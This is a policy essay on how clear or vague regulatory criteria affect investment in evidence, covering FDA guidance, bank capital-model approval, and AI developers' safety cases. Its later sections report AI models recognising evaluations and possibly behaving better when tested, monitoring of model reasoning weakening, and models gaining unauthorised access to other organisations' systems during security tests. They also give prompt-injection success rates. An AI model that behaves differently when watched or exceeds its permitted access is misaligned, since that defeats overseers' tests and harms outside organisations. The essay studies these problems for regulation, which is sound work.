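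Draft guidance in December 2025 described when companies developing antibodies with a single target could shorten or leave out six-month safety studies in monkeys. Companies can act on this more easily than on the general permission in the 2022 law, because it names a study they may be able to skip.

Even so, a cautious company may run the animal study. Suppose skipping it saves $2 million. If the FDA then asks for it, the company must spend the $2 million after all and loses another $18 million because its trial starts late. The expected cost of skipping the study is $20 million times the chance that the FDA asks for it, so skipping it saves money on average only if that chance is below 10%. A company that was 85% sure of acceptance would still run the study.

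A company might use the new method alongside the established test. Running both on the same drug produces the comparison the FDA needs to judge the new method. But each company that does this pays for two tests instead of one, and the comparison helps others only if the company shares it.

Companies that sell drugs internationally have another reason to be cautious about replacing animal studies. Guidelines that American, European and Japanese regulators developed together still call for animal studies of most drugs before large human trials. A company that plans to sell in all three markets gains little if only the FDA accepts an alternative. The FDA keeps applications to begin human trials confidential, so it is hard to measure how many companies now leave out animal studies.

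The liver chip made by the company Emulate shows how long the remaining steps can take. In a 2022 study of 27 drugs, Ewart and colleagues, many of them from Emulate, found that the chip identified 87% of the drugs that harm the human liver and flagged none of the safe ones. The FDA accepted a letter of intent for the chip into ISTAND in September 2024, almost two years after Congress allowed such evidence. By the end of July 2026, ISTAND had still not qualified any methods. Friends of Cancer Research expects alternatives to animal tests to face many of the same difficulties as biomarkers, including doubt about whether acceptance for one drug will carry over to another.

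### How the FDA judges evidence from AI

Companies increasingly use AI to produce some of the evidence in a drug application. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a way to judge such evidence in draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers laboratory and animal work, human trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the draft excludes drug discovery.

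The guidance has seven steps. The company first states the question the AI model will help answer, and then the model's context of use. Next, it assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. It then writes a plan for showing that the model is credible, carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate for its purpose.

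In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to predict which trial participants are at low risk. Those participants would go home after a dose while the others stay under observation. The company would rely on the model alone to decide who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence. In another example, a factory uses an AI model to check that vials contain the right amount of a drug, but it also tests samples from each batch. The model has less influence there, so weaker evidence may be enough.

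If a model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards or change the model. A disappointing result therefore need not waste the whole investment. Ashdown lost everything if the regulator refused its inspection evidence, but under an approach like this it might have kept part of the value by using inspection to support a smaller claim.

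The draft is much closer to a principles-based rule than to a prescriptive standard. The FDA tells companies how to decide how much evidence they need, but it doesn't endorse any particular AI technique or set a general accuracy threshold. It also encourages companies to discuss their plans with officials early. Those discussions matter because a company and the FDA could follow the same seven steps and still disagree about how much testing a high-risk model needs.

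The guidance appears to remain a draft. Vaibhavi M. (2026), in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility*, still described it as a draft in September 2026, 20 months after its release. An FDA (2026) web page from November calls a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the FDA had lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer, and that it was unclear who was leading its work on AI. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

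Companies have not waited for the FDA to finalize its criteria. The FDA said in early 2025 that the use of AI in evidence about drugs had grown "exponentially" since 2016, according to the law firm Troutman (2025), so most of that growth came before the FDA had proposed any criteria. In June 2026, officials quoted by RAPS's *DIA* reported a rising number of applications that combined AI with data from ordinary medical care. This suggests that companies will use a new method before a regulator has published its criteria. However, AI also became much cheaper and more capable over the same period, and companies can often use the same AI tools to speed up their own research. A method with no use outside the application would be a stricter test. PathAI's software for scoring biopsies in drug trials is closer to that kind of method, and it took more than five years to qualify.

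## Bank models: fixed tests against supervisory judgement

Supervisors have judged banks' own statistical models since the 1990s, long before the FDA began to consider evidence from AI. These models estimate how much a bank might lose, and if the supervisor approves a model, its results help set how much capital the bank must hold. Supervisors have tried a simple numerical test, near-complete freedom of method, a stricter set of tests, and broad principles, and banks responded very differently to each.

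### What an approved model is worth

A bank's capital is mostly money from its shareholders, who bear losses before depositors and other lenders do. Regulators require more capital against riskier assets. Capital costs a bank more than debt, so banks want the requirement to be low.

A bank can calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses with a formula that regulators supply or, with approval, with its own model. According to the Bank of England, the formula is simpler but typically requires more capital. *Cost benefit analysis* (2026), by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks, estimates that the median requirement under the new formula would be about £2.1 billion among British firms that already have approved models. Limited data suggest that a firm's own model would require about two thirds as much, a reduction of £0.7 billion.

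The annual saving is much smaller, because the firm has to replace the capital with debt. The regulator assumes that firms cut their actual capital by 65p for every £1 fall in the requirement. Capital costs them 12.5% a year and debt about 4.1% after tax, but half of that difference disappears because investors demand higher returns from a bank with more debt. The saving is therefore

£700 million × 0.65 × (12.5% − 4.1%) × 0.5 = about £19 million a year.

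The regulator had no data on the extra cost of running a model to the required standard, so it assumed the cost would equal 80% or 90% of the saving. That leaves a net gain of only £1.9 million to £3.8 million a year.

With such a thin margin, a little doubt can deter a bank. Suppose the bank pays for the model whether or not the supervisor accepts its results. If the cost is 80% of the saving, the bank needs at least an 80% chance of acceptance to break even. Ashdown's inspection method, which cost 40% of what it would be worth if accepted, needed only a 40% chance. Criteria that are expensive to meet therefore make banks more sensitive to uncertainty about acceptance, which is one reason the effects of cost and uncertainty are hard to separate in practice.

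### Counting bad days

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, opened the way for banks to use their own models for trading risk. The models estimate "value at risk", here the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. A bank with a one-day value at risk of £10 million expects to lose more than that about once in 100 trading days.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes how supervisors check a bank's model. Every quarter, the bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts the "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than its model predicted. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

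In simplified terms, a bank in the green zone had to hold three times its measured risk as capital. Five exceptions normally raised the multiplier to 3.4, nine raised it to 3.85, and ten or more raised it to 4.

A correct model can still have an unlucky year. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions and of leaving the green zone through bad luck alone.

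| Share of days the model really covers | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off would work well. If supervisors rejected models after one exception, they would reject 91.9% of the correct ones. If they waited for ten, they would accept 77.9% of models that cover only 97% of days.

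The Committee therefore combined a fixed test with judgement. In the yellow zone, the bank normally has to hold more capital unless it can show its model is sound. For instance, it might trace the exceptions to one trading unit or to a burst of market turmoil that almost no model would have predicted. In the red zone, the increase is automatic in all but the most extraordinary cases. The Committee knew the test was weak, but it preferred a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", to judgement alone.

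The multiplier also removes most of the reward for understating risk. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model that covers only 97% of days gives a risk figure about 19% too low. With a constant multiplier of 3, the bank would hold 19% less capital. But if supervisors always apply the increases, the multiplier averages about 3.63 for this model and 3.05 for a correct one. The bank then holds only about 4% less capital, and it also risks losing its approval.

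This test leaves banks free to choose and change their modelling methods, since it assesses only the predictions. ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024), a report by a trade association and the consultancy EY, draws on interviews with 26 global banks. Those with approved models under the older rules applied them to an average of 85% of their trading books. The lower capital requirement was a large part of the attraction, so the clarity of the test does not fully explain why these banks used models so widely.

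The test has also lasted. The Basel Committee's current rules use the same zones and still raise the multiplier by about 13% for five exceptions and by a third for ten. A bank that built its systems around the test in 1996 could have kept using them for three decades.

But a bank could score well and still be unsafe. The score depends on how many losses exceed value at risk, regardless of their size, although the Committee encouraged supervisors to consider size too. A bank whose losses narrowly exceed its value at risk five times enters the yellow zone, while one that loses 20 times its value at risk on a single day can stay in the green. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026), trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis exceeded the capital that the rules required.

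### Freedom of method, then abolition

Banks also risk losing money through fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems, which regulators call operational risk. The Basel rules of 2004 included an Advanced Measurement Approach that let approved banks estimate these losses with their own methods. A bank had to consider its own past losses, losses at other firms, expert scenarios and the quality of its controls, but could largely choose how to combine them. The resulting capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000.

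Supervisors could not check this by counting exceptions. Over 20 years, a model that correctly covers 999 years in 1,000 has a 2% chance of even one exception. A model that covers only 99 years in 100 would still have an 82% chance of no exceptions. Supervisors had to judge the reasoning behind the models instead, and different methods gave quite different results for similar risks.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the approach, citing its complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks' results. The final rules of December 2017 replaced it with a single formula based on a bank's income and, where national regulators chose, its past losses.

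Abolition hurt banks that invested late more than those that invested early. Suppose a model cost 10 to build and saved 2 a year, so a bank needed five years to recover its money, ignoring interest. A European bank that won approval in 2008 could have used its model until the EU adopted the new formula in January 2025, long enough to recover the cost more than three times over. At the start of 2018, the new formula was due in January 2022. A bank considering the same model then could count on only two years of savings, worth 4, if the model took two years to build.

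The EU's delay would have given that bank five years of savings, just enough to break even, but the bank could not have known this in 2018. Announcing that a rule will be abolished can therefore stop new investment years before the rule ends.

The statistical models lost their regulatory purpose, but some of the work kept its value. Banks still use records of past losses to manage fraud and system failures, and the staff who built the models could move to other projects. However, the EU and the UK chose not to let past losses affect the new capital requirement, so better records no longer reduce the capital a bank must hold there.

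Freedom of method attracted investment, and banks built many different models. But supervisors had no reliable way to compare them and eventually abandoned the whole category of models, so vague criteria alone do not explain the waste. A developer who relies on a broad principle therefore has to consider both whether officials will accept its method and whether they will keep accepting methods of that kind.

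### Clear tests that drove banks away

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee rewrote the rules for trading risk. It kept backtesting but added several tests, many with exact numerical thresholds. It also made the standard formula more sensitive to risk, to give banks a better alternative to their own models.

When the Committee first consulted on the rules in 2012, most banks with approved models expected to use the new models just as widely. By 2024, ISDA found that many planned to switch entirely to the formula. Those that still wanted approval planned to use their models for only 15% to 40% of their trading books.

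Counts of the remaining applicants vary but are all small. *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that at least ten banks worldwide intended to apply. Another Risk.net article, *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction*, identifies only four. In Britain, 13 firms have approval under the old rules, and the Prudential Regulation Authority expects one to three to adopt the new models if it leaves the rules unchanged.

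Part of the explanation is that nobody knew when the rules would start. The Basel Committee's members first agreed on January 2022, then January 2023. The EU later chose January 2025 but postponed the rules twice, to January 2027. Britain has moved its date for internal models to January 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a clear starting date.

ISDA reports that several banks had invested early and heavily, for example by cleaning up their data and aligning the systems of traders and risk managers. As the dates slipped, they moved money and staff to other work and concentrated on the formula until the rules became clearer. This is unusually direct evidence of firms waiting, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts. But it comes from banks that wanted looser rules, and they might have chosen the formula anyway.

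Banks also objected to the profit and loss attribution test, which checks whether a bank's risk model resembles the more detailed models that its traders use. For each trading desk, the bank calculates daily profits and losses with both sets of models. One statistic measures whether the two series rise and fall together. The other finds the largest gap between their distributions. For instance, if the traders' models show a loss of more than £10,000 on 100 days out of 250, and the risk model shows such a loss on only 68, the gap at that point is 32 ÷ 250, or about 0.13.

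Under the Basel standard, a desk passes if the correlation is at least 0.80 and the gap is no more than 0.09. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. In between, it keeps its model but pays a surcharge. These criteria are about as clear as a regulator could make them, but banks told ISDA they could not predict whether a desk would keep passing.

The test is especially hard for well-hedged desks to pass, because their gains and losses mostly cancel out. Suppose such a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of £20,000, and minor mismatches between the two models, such as different holiday calendars, add random errors of the same size. If the results and errors both follow a bell curve, the correlation is about 0.69, and the desk fails. An unhedged desk with the same errors but a standard deviation of £200,000 would be ten times as risky, yet it would have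 a correlation of about 0.99 and easily pass that part of the test.

Failing the attribution test is also far more expensive than a poor backtest, though both tests are noisy. If a desk's own model requires two thirds as much capital as the formula, losing the model raises the desk's requirement by half. Five exceptions in a backtest raise the requirement by only 13%, and the bank can argue that it was unlucky.

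Regulators now accept much of this criticism. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) acknowledges that desks have struggled to pass the test even when their models may not be at fault. It makes the test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, with no direct effect on capital. The Prudential Regulation Authority proposed a similar three-year period in June 2026, after finding that a "surprisingly small number" of firms planned to use models. *The Basel endgame*, by the software vendor ActiveViam, says the American proposal would drop the correlation measure and suspend the other measure for three years.

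These changes remove the immediate danger, but a bank that needs more than three years to recover the cost of its model still has to guess what the test will look like when it becomes binding.

The most common complaint in the interviews concerned the strict data rules for risk factors, the market prices and rates that affect a desk's results. To include a risk factor in its model, a bank generally needs 24 verifiable prices from the past year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 prices in total. It must hold extra capital for any factor that fails this test. Two banks with identical investments can face different capital requirements because one has better access to price data.

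Banks had expected data vendors to pool prices from many firms, which would have made this rule easier to meet. But few banks adopted the models, so vendors had little reason to develop such a service, as the European Commission explains. Without it, the models stayed expensive and fewer banks wanted them, an effect that the rule's designers probably did not intend.

The new Basel rules also limit how much capital a bank can save by using approved models. An "output floor" will eventually stop its total requirement from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas produce. Suppose the formulas require 90 for loans and 10 for trading, so the floor is 72.5. If approved credit models have already reduced the loan figure to 60, the bank's total would be 70, and the floor raises it to 72.5. A trading model that saved another 3 would leave the requirement at 72.5, so the bank has no capital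 reason to want that model approved, however clear the criteria are.

The table groups these reasons by type of obstacle. The interviewers counted only complaints about parts of the model rules, and a bank could name more than one.

| Reason for giving up models | Main obstacle | Banks naming it, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dates kept moving | Criteria may change | Not counted |
| Attribution test | Clear threshold, unpredictable result | 13 |
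| Extra capital for factors with too few prices | Strict criteria | 18 |
| Collecting enough price data | Costly evidence | 7 |
| Output floor | Smaller reward | Not counted |

On these figures, strictness put off more banks than unpredictability did, though the categories overlap. Banks also described the extra capital for missing prices as hard to predict. Very few complaints were about vague wording, which suggests that more precise rules would not have brought many banks back.

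Banks kept modelling their risks and cut back mainly on work whose only purpose was to win approval. All 26 said they would continue to manage their risks carefully whichever approach they used for capital, and many were considering new internal measures that used parts of the regulatory model but left out the price-data test.

### Approved credit models that understated risk

Approved models can also determine how much capital a bank holds against its loans. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and, in some cases, how much it would lose in a default. The regulator's formula then turns these estimates into a capital requirement.

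Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, examined what happened when German banks moved to model-based regulation. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the study could compare loans under approved models with loans under the older, simpler rules. An earlier version of the paper found that the default rates banks estimated were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates.

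For a typical corporate loan, the Basel formula requires about €7.40 of capital per €100 lent if the estimated chance of default is 1%, and about €9.20 if it is 2%. A bank that reported 1% when the true figure was 2% would hold about a fifth less capital than it should.

The errors were unlikely to be accidental, since Behn and colleagues found that banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates but needed less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff recognised risks that the approved models left out.

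Supervisors had fewer chances to catch such errors than they did with trading models. Suppose a bank with 400 borrowers reports a 1% default rate. If defaults were independent, a supervisor who questioned the model after eight or more defaults in a year would challenge a correct model about 5% of the time. But if the true rate were 2%, the supervisor would miss the problem about 45% of the time. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which makes a few good years even less informative.

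The German evidence complicates the case for giving firms certainty. Approval encouraged banks to invest in models, but some of the return came from making risks look smaller. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point to the advantages of simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. Such a rule would limit what a bank could gain from a model that understates its risks, but it would also reduce the reward for an accurate one.

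European regulators instead tightened the rules for models. Grant Thornton's *Exploring internal ratings based models* (2026) describes a "repair programme" that the European Banking Authority (EBA) launched in 2016. The programme set stricter standards and made methods more uniform, so that differences in capital would reflect differences in risk rather than modelling choices.

### Machine learning stays out of capital models

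Banks can use machine learning both in models that need a supervisor's approval for capital purposes and in models that don't, which makes it a useful comparison. A 2021 EBA discussion paper, drawing on a 2019 industry survey, reported that banks commonly used machine learning to decide on loans and monitor borrowers but tended to avoid it in the models that set their capital. When they did use it in those models, it mostly had a supporting role, such as choosing variables or checking the results of a conventional model.

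Banks saw the regulatory requirements as an obstacle because complex models are harder to interpret and explain. This looks like the same preference for familiar methods that led Ashdown to keep its test battery. The banks had already invested in learning the technique and found it useful, but they held back from using it where a supervisor had to accept the result.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of doubt about acceptance. A capital model needs many years of data and stable results, while a fraud detector may work better if the bank retrains it every few weeks. Significant changes to an approved capital model may need fresh approval, which is costly even if the bank is sure to get it. Some banks may also have judged correctly that a small gain in accuracy was not worth losing a model their staff understood.

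The EBA responded by proposing principles rather than a list of approved algorithms or a minimum score for explainability. Among them were that staff should understand the model and that banks should avoid unnecessary complexity. In July 2025 the European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide for banks with internal models, confirming that they may use the technique. But it expects a model's performance to justify its complexity, so banks still have to persuade a supervisor that the gain in accuracy is large enough.

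### American guidance without a pass mark

American regulators took a broader approach in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7, which covered almost any model a bank relied on, from pricing loans to detecting money laundering. Banks were supposed to check the reasoning behind each model, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor it in use. Independent experts with enough authority to force changes had to challenge each model. But the guidance set no numerical limit like the five exceptions in a backtest, so each bank chose its own limits and defended them to its examiner.

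The guidance applied to most large American banks at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group for measuring its effect on investment. It seems to have become stricter in practice than on paper. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, clarified that the guidance did not require small banks to validate their models every year, presumably because some banks or examiners had treated a flexible principle as a fixed annual requirement.

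In April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the same ideas but is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple spreadsheet calculations and software that only follows fixed rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks these exclusions should help banks that had been unsure which tools needed the full set of checks.

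The new guidance also says that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. This makes it less risky for a bank to try an unusual way to validate a model. It also reduces the pressure to validate models at all, so the change could encourage new methods or let banks spend less on existing ones.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other kinds of AI. A bank that uses machine learning to predict defaults can therefore consult the guidance, while one that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has to rely on its general risk management. The second bank must still operate safely, but it has even less indication of what evidence would satisfy an examiner.

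Regulators have started to fill this gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. A separate OCC framework (2026) tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions and fraud detection. It covers testing and extending model risk management, and includes an illustrative way to sort systems by risk.

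State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have told banks more about what to expect. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published the questions examiners may ask, the documents they may request and the risk tiers they may use. A bank can use these to prepare for an inspection, although there is still no passing score.

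### Early access to the regulator

A regulator can also reduce a firm's doubts by working with it before a product launch. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has done this since 2016 through a "sandbox", in which selected firms test financial products on real customers under supervision. The firms get advice on how the rules apply to them, but no new fixed criteria.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024) measured the effect of entering the sandbox. Firms entered in groups at different times, so the study could compare those that had entered with similar firms that had not. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to apply for patents.

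The study found evidence consistent with two explanations. Investors may have learned that a firm was promising because the regulator had examined it before admitting it. Firms may also have found it cheaper to work out and meet the rules. The 15% is therefore not an estimate of what clearer criteria alone would achieve. The regulator also chose which firms to admit, and comparing firms that entered at different times reduces the resulting bias but may not remove it.

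Capital raised also reflects investors' confidence in the whole company, so the funding figures do not show whether firms spent more on evidence of safety.

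## Whether the lessons hold for AI developers

Bank supervisors could set a pass mark for trading models because they can count how often a model is wrong over about 250 trading days a year. The harms that most worry AI regulators are too rare to count this way. Regulators would therefore have to base a pass mark on developers' arguments and test results, and recent reviews of that evidence suggest they cannot yet do so for the largest risks.

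### Right conclusions from weak evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, provides the closest thing to an official verdict on a developer's safety evidence. It has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

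A regulator that asked only whether the risk was low would have passed this report, but one that asked whether the report showed this would have failed it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similarly divided verdict for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's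 internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

The doubt about detection is the most serious obstacle to a pass mark. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a developer's methods give a "low risk" result for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. A low-risk result then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8.6%. If the methods gave that result for just 10% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. A regulator needs to know how often a method misses danger before it can interpret a low-risk result.

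Researchers can estimate this by training models with deliberate faults and checking whether the method finds them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on experience of this kind but concludes from it only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

### A clear threshold that nobody can measure

Anthropic also has a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research enough to cause concern. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes this threshold as double the pace of progress before AI began to help. In August the company judged that it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before.

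METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

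Two careful assessors could agree completely about the AI and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold, because they differ on how much of researchers' time coding used to take. Suppose AI makes coding three times faster and changes nothing else. If coding used to take 60% of researchers' time, they now work about 1.7 times as fast. If it took 75%, they work twice as fast, which meets the threshold.

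### Models that suspect a test

Most safety evidence comes from watching what a model does in a test, and models have become good at recognising tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

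A pass mark could be badly misleading if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test tasks, officials will see it break the rules in only 0.08% of them. It would meet a pass mark of 0.1%, although in ordinary use it could break the rules 25 times as often as the test suggested.

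Officials could count only the tasks in which the model showed no suspicion. To be 95% confident that the true violation rate was below 1%, they would need about 300 such tasks without a violation. Because these tasks make up only 4% of the total, officials would have to run about 7,500 tasks to get 300. Even then, the model might have had suspicions that it did not express.

AISI's figure does not show that the model behaved differently when it suspected a test. A model might consider the possibility and still behave as usual, or it might have the same suspicion in real use and behave well there too. But a pass mark based on behaviour needs some evidence that models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind cannot provide that evidence.

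METR had already raised the problem in March. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was that test recognition might have weakened the evidence that the model was well behaved (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

All this makes Ashdown's inspection method more attractive, since it might reveal a suspicion that the model never puts into words. A criterion could also go out of date quickly. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring work in AISI's tests after May 2026. By December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A standard written in May that accepted this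 monitoring as sufficient could have needed revision within seven months.

### The uneven use of safety cases

A regulator could set a pass mark for the whole safety case instead of a single test, but developers do not yet submit arguments in a common form. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies have adopted frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models improve, but these frameworks are plans rather than safety cases.

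Anthropic has gone beyond planning and argued, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), that its models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. By August 2026, the company's argument about misalignment had grown to eight main claims, several with supporting claims.

Many of those claims depend on words such as "unlikely". One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reviewer who takes these to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work would put the remaining risk at 2%. A reviewer who reads them as 1% and 80% would put it at 0.2%. A regulator could demand numbers, but the developer would have to produce them by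 the same sort of judgement.

A pass mark would also change how developers write these reports. In August Anthropic raised its own estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models. If a rating of "very low" had been the condition for selling a model, Anthropic would have lost its approval by being candid. A developer in this position has a strong reason not to raise its rating. Banks faced a similar incentive, and those with more to gain from understating risk tended to understate it more.

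### Criteria that regulators could write now

Regulators can still set standards for the quality of evidence. METR's complaints about the staff survey could easily become rules on sample size and missing answers. A regulator could also require developers to report how often a model suspected it was being tested, and to measure how often their methods miss planted faults. Ashdown would then know what to find out about its inspection method, although it still would not know what miss rate was acceptable.

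Regulators could also set a pass mark for some narrow results. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model an input designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when allowed ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker allowed 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. The same model could therefore look quite safe or almost defenceless, depending on how many attempts the rule allowed. A regulator can specify the number of attempts, but has to keep updating the attacks.

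A fixed pass mark for the overall risk of catastrophe is premature, though, because nobody has shown that current methods can reliably distinguish models that meet it from models that don't.

### Investment without a pass mark

Developers are spending money on safety evidence even though they have no set standard to meet. The prospect of regulation may partly explain this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* found that staff use that prospect to win budgets for responsible AI work, and it recommends that policymakers take advantage of this effect. The review also describes obstacles that clearer criteria would do little to remove, including poor training and uneven support from employers.

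The studies in the review describe this effect better than they measure it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. An employee who won a budget by mentioning a future law knows that the argument was persuasive, but not what the budget would have been without it. The review also stops in August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and most of the work it covers has little to do with catastrophic risk.

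Internal policies and accidents seem to have prompted some of the work at the largest developers. Anthropic wrote its 2025 pilot report as practice for duties that its own safety policy might later impose. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a much larger effort. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff realised that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident.

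Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company widened its search because it had discovered a failure, not because it faced a new criterion, and it had discovered that failure partly because it needed to show its records to an outsider. This fits the view that consequences and scrutiny matter more than clarity. However, the work came after the harm, and one AI model's review of another's conduct is useful evidence only if the reviewer is reliable.

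### What the spending figures leave out

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, and a total would not show how much went to new methods. Figures for the wider market don't show this either. DSIT's 2024 research estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in Britain and together contributed about £1 billion to the economy, but only 84 of them specialised in it. Most AI assurance work involves checking ordinary business systems with existing techniques.

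*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin, whose concerns include deals for $500 billion of computing power. For a rough sense of scale, Ashdown's $10 million inspection method would cost 0.002% of that amount. A company of this size could easily afford the tools, so it is more likely to hesitate over skilled researchers' time or a delayed release.

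Amodei replied by listing safety measures that he said had been very costly for the company, including support for California's law, strong safeguards against biological misuse and a delay to the Mythos model. He attributed the biological safeguards to worrying trial results and potential attempts at misuse that the company had detected and blocked. His list is some evidence that developers will pay for safety measures without knowing exactly what a regulator wants. But it comes from the chief executive, and it mostly concerns making models safer rather than finding better ways to show that they are safe.

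Calvin also objected that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. He criticised its separate "frontier compliance framework", written for laws such as California's, as weaker than its main safety policy and lacking binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. If Anthropic acted partly to avoid the risk of a Californian penalty for broken promises, the law encouraged it to promise less, regardless of how it later behaved.

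### After the June withdrawal

The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June is a possible test of whether regulators' doubts redirect spending. Officials had objected to the models' defences against jailbreaks, so one might have expected Anthropic and its rivals to spend more on those defences and on proving they worked.

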